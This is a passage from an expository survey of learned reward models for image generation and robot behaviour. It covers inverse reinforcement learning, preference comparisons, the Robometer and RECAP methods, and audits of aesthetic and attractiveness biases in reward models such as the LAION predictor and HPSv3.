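Adding the flattening to AlignProp gives stronger evidence. On a set of test prompts, ordinary AlignProp raised the HPS score from about 24 to 25 but lowered PickScore slightly below the original model's 20.6. With flattening, HPS reached 32.0 and PickScore 21.5. AlignProp was the weakest of the four methods tested on the trained reward, and the others gained much less from flattening. For DRTune, which backpropagates through a spaced-out selection of steps, ordinary training on the newer Stable Diffusion 3 lowered PickScore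 from 22.40 to 22.33, while training with flattening gave 22.41, barely above the original model.

Kim and Sim didn't measure diversity, but they used FID to measure how far the finetuned model's pictures had moved from the original model's. Flattening reduced this distance from 76 to 49 for ReFL but increased it from 89 to 93 for DRTune, so it doesn't reliably keep a model close to its base. They also asked 17 people to compare pictures, but consider that study too small to settle whether the higher scores mean better pictures.

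## Learning a reward for behaviour from comparisons and demonstrations

Judging a robot's behaviour takes longer than comparing two pictures, which a person can do at a glance. The person has to watch the robot for the whole task, and the moment that matters may last half a second. Researchers who want a learned reward for behaviour therefore try to get it from demonstrations they already have, or from as few judgements as possible.

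### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning learns behaviour from a reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which demonstrated behaviour would be a good choice. The inverse approach is appealing because the reward might capture the reason for a movement, which could help a robot behave well even after someone rearranged the room.

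Learning a reward from demonstrations is difficult because many rewards fit the same demonstrations. Suppose the laptop's owner shows the robot ten times how to carry a full cup to the shelf, going round the laptop every time. A reward that penalises holding liquid above electronics fits these demonstrations, but so does one that penalises holding anything above a silver object, or one that penalises the right half of the table, where the laptop is. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, since it makes all routes equally good. These rewards can lead to different behaviour once someone moves the laptop or replaces it with a black one, but the demonstrations include neither case.

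Rewards can also differ at every step and still express the same preferences. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state and define

$$r'(s_t, s_{t+1}) = r(s_t, s_{t+1}) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If all attempts start in the same state and end in the same state, their total rewards shift by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. This ambiguity is mostly harmless, whereas the confusion between electronics and silver objects is dangerous. A well-chosen $\Phi$ can even speed up learning by giving feedback earlier.

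Wang and colleagues, who built the dataset of robot mistakes and recoveries, outline how the main methods choose among the candidates. Apprenticeship learning describes each trajectory by a list of features $f(\tau)$, such as its length or the time the cup spends above the laptop, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum $w \cdot f(\tau)$. It then looks for a policy with the same average features as the demonstrator. Such a policy earns the same average reward as the demonstrator whatever the weights are, so the weights don't need to be found. But the list has to include the features the person cares about.

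Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning picks the most spread-out distribution of trajectories that still matches the demonstrator's features. When actions have predictable effects, this is

$$p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{w \cdot f(\tau)}$$

which is the KL-penalised optimum for $\beta = 1$ and a base model that treats all trajectories as equally likely. The reward difference between two trajectories is then the logarithm of how much more often the demonstrator chooses one of them. If there is one trajectory for each route and the owner goes round the laptop 95 times out of 100, the difference is $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$. If the owner always goes round, no finite difference fits exactly, the same problem that arises in the Bradley-Terry model when one item wins every comparison. The formula also can't distinguish a clumsy owner with a strong preference from a careful owner with a mild one.

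Later methods replace the hand-chosen features with neural networks. GAIL, for example, trains a discriminator to distinguish the expert's states and actions from the learner's, much as the adversarial image rewards distinguish reference pictures from generated ones. The relative reward extracted from two diffusion models is closely related. In all of these, the reward explains what the demonstrator did. Wang and colleagues contrast this with progress models, which score how far a task has advanced without requiring the robot to copy the demonstrator's movements.

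### Comparing short clips

Comparisons can resolve cases that demonstrations leave ambiguous, because people can judge behaviour that no demonstrator would show. For example, someone who watches a robot carry a cup over a black laptop can reject that behaviour.

Deep reward learning from such judgements began with Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their agent acted in a simulator or a video game. From time to time, a person saw two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned a reward $\hat r$ for every single step by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the totals:

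$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^A_t, a^A_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^A_t, a^A_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^B_t, a^B_t)}$$

The agent trained on this reward by reinforcement learning while the comparisons continued, so people were always judging its current behaviour.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. It is hard to write a reward for this movement by hand. The experiments used 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. People saw less than 1% of what the agent did.

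Collecting comparisons throughout training mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The reward model was trained only on clips of early play, so it had no information about the states the improved agent reached.

### One game agent, from imitation to a learned reward

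Christiano's agents started from random behaviour, whereas Jelley and colleagues started with an agent that already imitated people. They then finetuned it on curated data and trained it with a learned reward, so their study of *Bleeding Edge* shows how the two methods affect each other.

The base agent is a transformer with 103 million parameters. It receives the last 32 frames of the game, about three seconds of play, and outputs the button presses and joystick positions of a game controller. Jelley and colleagues trained it on 71,940 recordings of individual players from 8,788 matches, 9,875 hours in all. They then ran it 1,000 times, each time from one of four starting points, and recorded which of the three jump pads it reached. It reached a pad in 56% of runs, while an agent that pressed buttons at random never reached one. Like human players, it favoured the middle pad.

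The curated stage used 300 successful runs, 100 to each pad, all with the game character used in the tests. After finetuning on these, the pretrained agent reached a pad 89% of the time and divided its runs more evenly among the pads. An agent trained on the 300 runs alone failed about twice as often, in roughly 20% of attempts. When it missed a pad and hit the wall behind it, it kept running into the wall, whereas the pretrained agent could turn round and try again. None of the 300 runs contained such a mistake, so the pretrained agent must have learned this recovery from the unselected recordings.

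The finetuned agent then made 2,400 new attempts, 1,000 for training the reward model and 1,400 for testing it. A written rule ranked attempts that reached the chosen pad first, those that reached another pad second, and those that reached none last. Within each group, shorter runs ranked higher. With about 100 comparisons, the reward model matched the rule on more than 90% of test pairs. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could label that many in less than an hour. They compared every attempt in a set with every other, so 100 comparisons correspond to a ranking of only about 15 attempts.

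The reward model needed so few comparisons because it used the agent's internal features. A version with random, untrained features did worse at every size. When the right-hand pad was the target, this version's accuracy fell as the number of comparisons grew, to about 20%, well below chance. Jelley and colleagues suspect that it had learned to prefer short runs from the bottom-left starting point, where 84% of the successful runs to that pad began. This would be the same problem as in the silver-laptop example, with a starting point in place of a colour.

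Finally, the agent trained against the reward with REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient methods. It uses the same gradient as DDPO, with controller inputs in place of denoising steps. Training took 9,600 attempts, about a day of play. Jelley and colleagues updated only the layers after the transformer and found they did not need a KL penalty, probably because this restriction already kept the agent close to its starting policy. When the left pad was the target, every reward model they tried produced an agent that consistently reached it, including the one trained on 100 comparisons.

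### Why the right-hand pad was harder

After a day of the same training, the agent reached the right-hand pad only about 40% of the time, even though this looks like the same task in mirror image.

The cause was the uneven mix of routes in the finetuned agent's runs. Its runs to the left pad began fairly evenly from all four starting points, but only 1% of its runs to the right pad began from the two starting points on the right. Jelley and colleagues had balanced the 300 curated runs by destination, which evidently didn't guarantee a balance of starting points for each destination. The base agent's routes were more varied, so curation had made the agent more reliable but left it with too few of the routes that the next stage needed.

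A rough calculation suggests that the reward had few successes to reinforce when the agent started on the right. Suppose the finetuned agent reaches the right pad in 30% of all runs, and half of all runs start on the right. If 1% of the successes come from those starts, the agent succeeds in about 0.6% of runs from the right, compared with 59% from the left. If it did not improve during training, its 4,800 attempts from the right would include about 29 successes. An agent that learned to succeed every time from the left and never from the right would succeed in 50% of all runs, not far above the 40% that Jelley and colleagues measured.

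They tested this explanation by skipping the curated stage and training the base agent directly against the reward. The agent learned the two sides more symmetrically, but more slowly and with a lower final success rate. Adding a short stage between finetuning and reinforcement learning worked better. They scored the 1,000 training attempts with the reward model, kept the top 20%, and had the agent imitate those, which amounts to one round of the selection that RAFT repeats. After reinforcement learning within the same budget, the agent reached the right pad almost every time.

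By the estimate above, the 1,000 attempts contained only about three successful runs from the right-hand starts, so the extra stage can't have shown the agent many of the missing routes. It probably made the agent more likely to head for the right pad from anywhere, which raised the number of successes that reinforcement learning could build on. If the curated agent never took a particular route, neither stage could select it.

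### Robometer: comparisons for failures, labels for successes

The game agent's reward model works for one task in one game. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) set out to train a single reward model for many robots and tasks, and the hardest part was handling failed attempts. Elapsed time can provide rough progress labels for a successful recording, as in *Large Reward Models*, but not for a failed one. Zhang and colleagues make the same point in *Dream2Reward* with the example of spilled liquid, which doesn't match any stage of a successful attempt.

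Liang and colleagues use progress labels where these make sense and comparisons elsewhere. A comparison can rank a successful attempt above one that ended with a dropped cup, without anyone deciding whether the failed attempt completed 30% or 60% of the task. Their dataset contains just over a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot and of people doing household tasks. Some recordings show failures from tests of other policies, and earlier reward models mostly couldn't use such failures.

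The model starts from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. In training it receives an instruction and two videos, each cut down to eight frames, and the loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}$$

The preference term trains the model to pick the video that better follows the instruction. The progress term trains it to estimate progress at every frame of the first video, and the success term trains it to predict whether the task is complete at each of those frames. At run time the model needs only one video, and its progress estimate serves as the reward.

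The comparisons come from three sources, none of which needed new human labels:

- **Different outcomes.** Two attempts at the same instruction form a pair if one succeeded and the other failed, or if existing scores rank one higher.
- **Different instructions.** A video of the right task beats a video of another task, and the progress target for the wrong one is zero throughout.
- **Rewound videos.** A recording that runs forwards beats a version of it in which part of the action plays backwards, as if the robot had undone its work.

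Wang and colleagues object to rewinding, which other progress models also use, because a reversed video can be physically impossible and may look nothing like a real mistake.

An experiment on new recordings from three universities measures the effect of each ingredient separately. One column of the table gives the correlation between the reward and elapsed time in successful attempts. The next column gives Kendall's $\tau$ for ranking failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. $\tau$ is the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order.

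| Training | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts | Reward gap, success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.31 means that 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. The correlation with time hardly changes, so a test on successful attempts would not have shown the improvement. RoboReward scored 0.50 on the ranking test with 4 billion parameters and 0.47 with 8 billion. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so much of its lead comes from the larger dataset.

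The comparisons affect the reward only indirectly, because the part of the network that picks the better video and the part that estimates progress share only the layers beneath them. Liang and colleagues also tried the Bradley-Terry approach, in which the model scores each video separately, but the ranking score fell to 0.33. They think a direct comparison works better because the model can relate details in one video to details in the other.

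The main test on a physical robot used Robometer to improve π0 without changing it. A small additional policy learned to choose the random noise from which π0 generates its actions, steering π0 towards behaviour it could already produce. Robometer supplied the rewards and determined when an attempt counted as a success, and people only reset the scene. Training took 10,000 steps, or up to 45 minutes on the simpler task. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

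| Task | π0 alone | Trained with RoboReward | Trained with Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Two stages | 20% | 20% | 70% |

RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Robometer evidently avoided this error here, but in the *CriticHack* experiments, training a policy with Robometer as the reward made wrong-drawer failures more common. Its wrong-instruction pairs may be so easy that it doesn't learn to distinguish one drawer from another, since two videos of different tasks usually differ in much more than which drawer moves.

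Robometer can also choose demonstrations. Liang and colleagues had it pick the 100 segments most relevant to a task from unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot, then finetuned π0.5 on them. On two tasks, the resulting policies succeeded 4.5 times as often, on average, as those trained on the best competing selection. Competing methods also found many relevant segments, but more of those segments showed failed or clumsy attempts.

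These results test different things. In their survey of progress rewards, Zhang and colleagues point out that a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress faithfully, and that an accurate progress estimate can still be unsuitable for controlling a robot. Robometer's evidence is fairly strong because it includes both rankings and trained robots, though only on a handful of physical tasks.

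### Policies that know which actions were good

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence used rewards to improve a robot policy without a policy gradient. A policy gradient needs the probability of an action, which flow-matching policies don't readily give. The method, RECAP, labels each action in the training data as good or bad and gives the policy that label as an input.

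People judge only whether each attempt succeeded. Each step then receives a reward of −1 until the attempt succeeds or fails, and failure adds a large penalty. A separate network, the value function, learns to predict the total reward still to come from the camera images and the instruction. For an attempt that will succeed, that total is minus the number of steps left.

The advantage of an action is how much better things went than the value function had predicted:

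$$A = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

During finetuning, $N$ is 50 steps, or one second of movement. Suppose the value function predicts 400 more steps, and one second later it predicts 330. The advantage is $-50 - 330 + 400 = 20$, so the robot has saved 20 steps. If the second prediction is 380 instead, the advantage is −30, perhaps because the gripper missed.

During training, the policy's input includes "Advantage: positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own actions count as positive. The policy learns to imitate all the data, good and bad, with these labels attached. At run time, the label is always positive. Ai and colleagues later used a similar input in π0.7, but with quality scores from annotators.

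In the ideal case, this has the same result as curated finetuning on the positive actions alone. If 40% of actions pass in some situation, each of those becomes 2.5 times as likely. In practice, the network also learns from the actions that don't pass. Amin and colleagues sometimes train the policy without the label too, so they can strengthen the label's effect at run time with classifier-free guidance. They do so sparingly, because strong guidance can make the movements too aggressive.

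The starting model had trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For each task, the team finetuned it on demonstrations, let it practise, and retrained it on all the data collected. An operator could take over on some attempts to correct a mistake, and RECAP labels all such corrections as positive. Amin and colleagues admit that even experts' corrections vary in quality, so some of those labels are probably wrong.

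The tasks were folding laundry, making espresso with a commercial machine, and assembling cardboard boxes for a factory. On espresso and the most varied laundry, the model had more than twice as many successes per hour after practice as after demonstrations alone, and its failure rate roughly halved. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the most varied laundry. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours without stopping.

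Folding T-shirts and shorts tests learning from rewards more cleanly, because the operators made no corrections. Two rounds of 300 attempts raised successes per hour by 50%. The box task needed more data, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Its successes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. On the T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues also compared RECAP with a policy-gradient method and with imitation weighted by advantage, using the same robot data. Both did far worse, and the weighted imitation produced slow policies.

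People can change the behaviour by changing what counts as success. In another test, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar faced up. The shirt started in a position from which the original policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

### Where the preferences came from

In most of this work on behaviour, a program made the choice or the researchers inferred the preference from whether the task succeeded, although the word "preference" suggests a person choosing.

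| Study | Source of the judgements |
|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | People in some runs, the simulator's own score in others |
| RAPL in simulation | A simulated person with a known reward |
| RAPL on a real robot | One person's 20 rankings per task, extended automatically |
| Jelley and colleagues | A written rule about jump pads and time |
| RoboReward | Altered instructions and shortened videos, with human scores for about a sixth of examples |
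| Liang and colleagues | Outcomes, instructions and frame order, with human progress scores for about 2% of recordings |
| Amin and colleagues | People's success labels and corrections, without comparisons |

Only two of these seven had people compare or rank attempts. Simulated judgements are useful because the researchers know the right answer and can measure how close the reward comes to it, but they leave out the errors that people make. If a rater picks the wrong clip at random 10% of the time, each comparison carries about half as much information as an error-free one, so it takes about 190 of them to match 100 error-free comparisons. At a 20% error rate, it takes about 360. Jelley and colleagues name label noise as a limitation of their study.

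Christiano and colleagues found that, on simulated robot tasks, comparisons made by people were typically between half as useful and just as useful as comparisons made by the simulator. On one task, the human comparisons were more useful, apparently because the team had told people to prefer a robot that stood upright, which helped it learn to walk.

Preferences inferred from success have a different gap, which more data of the same kind won't close. Robometer's training never pairs two full successes at the same instruction, so the model doesn't learn which one people would rather see. RECAP does rank successes, but by speed. A route that carries the full cup over the laptop gets the higher value if it reaches the shelf sooner, unless the person labelling the attempts counts it as a failure.

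## Whose judgements the data and rewards carry

A reward inferred from whether a robot succeeded reflects almost nothing about taste, while a reward trained on people's ratings of pictures reflects a good deal of the raters' taste. Once such a reward model is public, researchers who know little about the raters use it to choose training data and to finetune and grade image models.

### What the LAION predictor scores highly

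The best-documented case is the LAION aesthetics predictor, which scores a picture from its CLIP embedding. In 2026, Taylor and colleagues audited it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, 81,444 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, and the set of about 1.2 billion web images that LAION released because they scored at least 4.5. The WikiArt works are mostly Western art from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. The audit compared images above and below a score of 6.5, a common threshold for high quality in computer vision research. About 625,000 of the web images reach it.

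Taylor and colleagues counted words in the captions of the web images. Mentions of women were more common above the threshold than expected by chance, and mentions of men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. "Woman" or "women" appears in 15,706 captions above the threshold, "lesbian" in 20 and "transgender" in 9. Captions that mention Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were also more likely to pass, while those that mention Jews or Muslims were less likely. Captions that mention Asian or African people passed more often than those that mention Europeans. The last result is hard to interpret because people writing captions often don't say that someone is white.

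Filtering the museum's images at a score of 6.5 would keep only 177, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. It would remove everything from the departments of Egyptian, Islamic, ancient West Asian, and Greek and Roman art, and from the one that covers Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Taylor and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the scores reflect white, Western tastes. But that last department has almost the same median score (4.71) as European sculpture and decorative arts (4.72), and Greek and Roman art has the lowest median of all (4.29). Much of the gap therefore seems to be between flat pictures and photographs of objects, as Taylor and colleagues also suggest.

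WikiArt mostly avoids this problem because its works are largely paintings:

| Works | Median score | Number scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Édouard Cortès, cityscapes | 7.09 | 208 of 214 |
| Antoine Blanchard, cityscapes | 6.94 | 168 of 170 |
| All portraits | 5.90 | 693 of 14,112 |
| All landscapes | 5.87 | 505 of 13,358 |
| Pablo Picasso | 5.51 | 1 of 762 |
| Salvador Dalí | 5.17 | 0 of 479 |
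| All abstract paintings | 4.94 | 0 of 4,968 |

Taylor and colleagues suggest calling the predictor a measure of photorealism. Users would then know what the score responds to, and the name wouldn't imply that realistic pictures are better.

### Who supplied the ratings

Taylor and colleagues pieced together the predictor's history from public code, datasets and an unlisted video to find out where these tendencies came from. The photograph ratings came from an English-language photography contest site between 2002 and 2012. A group of 294 AI enthusiasts rated the generated images, and the 50 most active contributed 87.4% of those ratings. Another 18 volunteers rated the logos. Most of the generated images and logos have a rating from only one person.

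The contest votes also measured something different from the other ratings, because voters judged each photograph against the theme of its contest. Photographs on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. Photographs that divided the voters were often unconventional, but the predictor was trained on average scores, which hide such disagreement.

Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, built the predictor alone. In the video, he says he chose its form by looking at the results and used his "subjective taste" to decide how to combine the datasets. He presented it as a work in progress and asked for volunteers to improve it, but LAION had not released a successor by January 2026.

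### One predictor, three uses

The predictor filtered the data for the first version of Stable Diffusion, and the RAFT experiment used it as both the training reward and the evaluation measure. It scores more than half of WikiArt's abstract paintings below 5, the data filter's threshold.

A simple example shows how these uses add up. Suppose that 20% of web pictures are abstract and the rest are realistic, and that the filter keeps realistic pictures three times as often as abstract ones. A model is trained on the filtered pictures, then finetuned with the predictor's score as the reward and a KL penalty at $\beta = 1$. Suppose also that every realistic picture scores 5.87 and every abstract one 4.94, which are the WikiArt medians for realism and abstract painting.

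| Stage | Abstract pictures | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Web pictures | 20% | 5.68 |
| After filtering | 8% | 5.80 |
| After training on the reward | 3% | 5.84 |

The average score rises twice although neither kind of picture has improved. A researcher who evaluates the final model with the same predictor will record progress, and would need a measure with different biases to find out what the model has lost. Even *Personalize at Test Time*, which aims to move image generation away from average taste, includes the LAION score among its checks on image quality.

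### Attractive faces

Reward models trained on comparisons have biases of their own. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, traced one such bias from raters to finished images. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated. Two faces in each set were in fact real photographs, which the researchers could compare without worrying about generation errors. Participants then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

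People tended to give the higher rank to the photograph they found more attractive, even when instructed to judge only image quality. The effect was stronger when they were instructed to rank by aesthetic preference. However, they rated attractiveness after ranking the photographs, so the rankings may have influenced the ratings.

To test reward models, Mannering and colleagues used an editing model to change one facial attribute at a time. They edited 100 celebrity faces, covering 40 attributes at four random strengths each, which gave 16,000 images. They then measured how closely each reward model's score followed the strength of the "attractive" edit when the caption was "a photo of a face":

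| Reward model | Correlation with the "attractive" edit |
|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 |
| MPS | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 |

For every model except ImageReward, plain CLIP and the LAION predictor, no attribute had a stronger correlation than attractiveness. ImageReward's instructions to annotators put the least emphasis on personal taste, which may explain why it differs. For plain CLIP and the LAION predictor, attractiveness was not among the five strongest attributes.

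The editing model may have changed more than attractiveness, so tests on unedited photographs probably give a better estimate of the effect's size. In two sets of real faces, HPSv3's score correlated with attractiveness labels at 0.35. Attractiveness would account for about 12% of the variation in score, which is modest but enough to matter once training maximises the score.

Public leaderboards turn people's votes into Elo ratings, and the gap between two models' ratings implies how often one should beat the other. Mannering and colleagues used the votes from their study to simulate 10,000 contests. When they matched the less attractive photographs against the more attractive generated faces, the generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. When they matched the more attractive photographs against the less attractive generated faces, the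 photographs led by only 12 Elo points, but the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller (10 points instead of 34). Attractive faces could therefore change a ranking, but the effect on a real leaderboard, where many prompts don't involve faces, is unknown.

Mannering and colleagues asked PixArt-α, an open image model, for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPS v2.1 reward. As the reward rose, the images moved away from the prompt, and the predicted attractiveness of the faces increased from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller test with 300 faces, a classifier found that 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. Finetuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same reward also made its faces more attractive, younger and more often female.

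They also propose a correction. If $S$ is the original score and $A$ the predicted attractiveness, the corrected score is $\hat S = S + aA + b$, with $a$ and $b$ chosen to minimise

$$\lVert S - \hat S \rVert^2 + \lambda\, I(A;\hat S)$$

The first term keeps the score close to the original, and the second penalises any information the new score carries about attractiveness. For HPSv3 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. But the correction depends on an attractiveness predictor trained on ratings from another group of people.

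### Asking for an ugly picture

A person might deliberately ask for an unattractive face, among many other things. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training image models towards a universal standard of beauty narrows artistic expression. They took 300 ordinary captions and used a VLM to rewrite them to ask for qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting, blur or bleak emotion. They then used several image generators to make one picture from each original caption and another from its rewritten version.

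Each reward model scored both pictures against the rewritten prompt. A large VLM, which agreed closely with human judges, decided which picture fitted that prompt better. The table shows how often each scorer chose the same picture:

| Scorer | Chose the better-fitting picture |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPS v2.1 | 56.5% |
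| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

Several of the reward models started from BLIP or CLIP, which have no preference training, so understanding the prompts was not the main obstacle. HPSv3 predicted ordinary preferences more accurately than the other reward models in its developers' comparison, but it did worse than guessing here. PickScore's result shows that preference training doesn't have to hurt performance this much, so the criticism applies to some reward models far more than to others.

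Guo and colleagues found the same pattern with emotions when they edited happy pictures to show anger, fear or sadness, changing as little else as possible. When the prompt asked for the negative emotion, HPSv3 chose the edited picture 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP chose correctly between 79% and 96% of the time. Guo and colleagues also collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur or film grain. HPSv3 scored clean generated versions 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, even though the prompts described the effects.

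Some finetuned generators had the same problem. DanceFlux is a version of the Flux model trained on HPS v2.1 and CLIP scores. Its picture for the rewritten prompt fitted that prompt better than its ordinary picture did in only about 36% of cases. It drew happy faces on request but usually failed with negative emotions. For these prompts, a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore also produced more conventionally attractive pictures than its base model, but its success rate was not significantly lower.

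Average taste is arguably a sensible default, since most people who ask for a picture of a dog want a pleasant one. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may use general preferences by default, but object when those preferences override an explicit request, because users may then adapt their own taste to what the model produces. They also point out that HPSv3's filter for confident verdicts discards the disagreements where unusual tastes would appear. Almost 89% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40.

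Their argument is strong for explicit requests. Nano Banana, a Google image model, followed the unconventional prompts well and also made good ordinary pictures, so developers don't have to choose between the two. Prompts that leave the style open are harder, because the model then has to follow somebody's taste.

### How much taste people share

An average of people's tastes is useful to the extent that they agree. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, had AI researchers compare pairs of pictures on aesthetics, anatomy, style and other qualities, then had college students compare some of the same pairs. The two groups' ratings correlated at 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the quality. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.34 to 0.7. This is substantial agreement, but AI researchers and college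 students are not a representative sample of people.

People agree less about graphic design. For *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) collected 12,000 comparisons of generated app screens from 20 professional designers. The designers' agreement was only 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 also means chance. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) found that two people chose the same screen 62.4% of the time. Agreement was around 66–68% for lists and search pages but only 54–57% for login pages and media players. With 62.4% agreement, the formula given earlier for the accuracy ceiling implies that even the best possible shared reward would predict one person's choice only 62% to 75% of the time.

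Some disagreement between raters has little to do with rival tastes. In *TASTE* (2026), designers rated AI-generated graphics on several qualities. In each group of five, the pair that disagreed most repeatedly included the same designer, and the other four didn't split into opposing camps. A personalised reward can learn a minority taste if it is consistent, but it can't predict careless or random choices.

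### Testing personalised rewards

*Personalize at Test Time* gives each user a reward of the form

$$r_u(x,c) = \lambda_u \cdot s(x,c)$$

where $s$ scores a picture $x$ for prompt $c$ on 50 shared dimensions, and $\lambda_u$ contains the weights that best explain user $u$'s past choices under the Bradley-Terry model. On the Pick-a-Pic data, personal weights predicted new choices 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points more accurately than common weights did. Accuracy reached about 77%. This may be slightly generous, because the Pick-a-Pic app keeps a winning picture for the user's next comparison. Unless the split kept prompts separate, the same picture could appear in both training and test pairs.

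The method's pictures also beat the unpersonalised model's in 63.0% of comparisons. But GPT-5.5 judged the comparisons from a profile of each user's recorded choices, and the users never saw the pictures.

In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 generated pictures, with around 15 people rating each picture. They used these to train a personalised reward model, which takes information about the rater as input. For new users who had supplied 15 ratings, it ranked pairs of pictures correctly 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, which had no information about the users. On pairs where people disagreed, the personalised model was right 61.4% of the time for users in its training data but only 55.2% for new users, compared with 50% for guessing.

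Maerten and colleagues then used several rewards to improve prompts for six people from the training data. A language model proposed new wordings, and the method kept the one whose picture received the highest reward. Participants compared the resulting pictures without knowing how they were made. The last column converts the Elo ratings into expected win rates.

| Reward used to choose the picture | Elo rating | Expected wins against the original picture |
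|---|---|---|
| Personalised to the viewer | 1065 | 57% |
| Personalised to another participant | 1038 | 53% |
| None (original picture) | 1016 | – |
| HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Q-Align, another general reward | 922 | 37% |

Personalisation helped, but pictures optimised for somebody else achieved almost half of the gain. A picture optimised for the viewer would beat one optimised for somebody else about 54% of the time. The larger difference was between this reward model and the two general ones, which both made the pictures worse. Better data, including ratings of pictures from recent generators, may therefore matter as much as knowing whose taste to follow.

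Personalisation also needs information about the user, and demographic details are a risky shortcut. Maerten and colleagues' model takes age, gender and nationality as inputs alongside past ratings. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) instead uses a VLM to infer a user's criteria from a few earlier choices. This avoids training a separate model for each person, but the VLM has its own aesthetic biases.

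*AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) compared the judgements of 19 VLMs with human ratings of photographs. When the prompt didn't describe a viewer, 17 of the 19 came closer to women's ratings than to men's. For overall appeal, 17 were also closest to people aged 22 to 25, and 17 to people with a university education. When the prompt included the viewer's gender and other details, 17 models came closer to men's answers about what emotion a picture evokes. These counts don't measure how much closer the models came to one group than to another. Still, describing a user to a VLM evidently doesn't ensure that it will judge as that user would.

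The other proposed remedy is to score several qualities separately, which makes the trade-offs visible and lets a user put less weight on, say, conventional beauty. But MPS already scores aesthetics, prompt match and detail separately, and its scores still rose with facial attractiveness. Raters don't fully separate the qualities either. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that people's aesthetic ratings closely followed their overall ratings, so a score for one quality can still reflect a general impression of the picture.

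RAPL's real-world robot test already used a personalised reward. One user both ranked the attempts and judged the results, so the test can't show whether anyone else would want the robot to handle the objects the same way.
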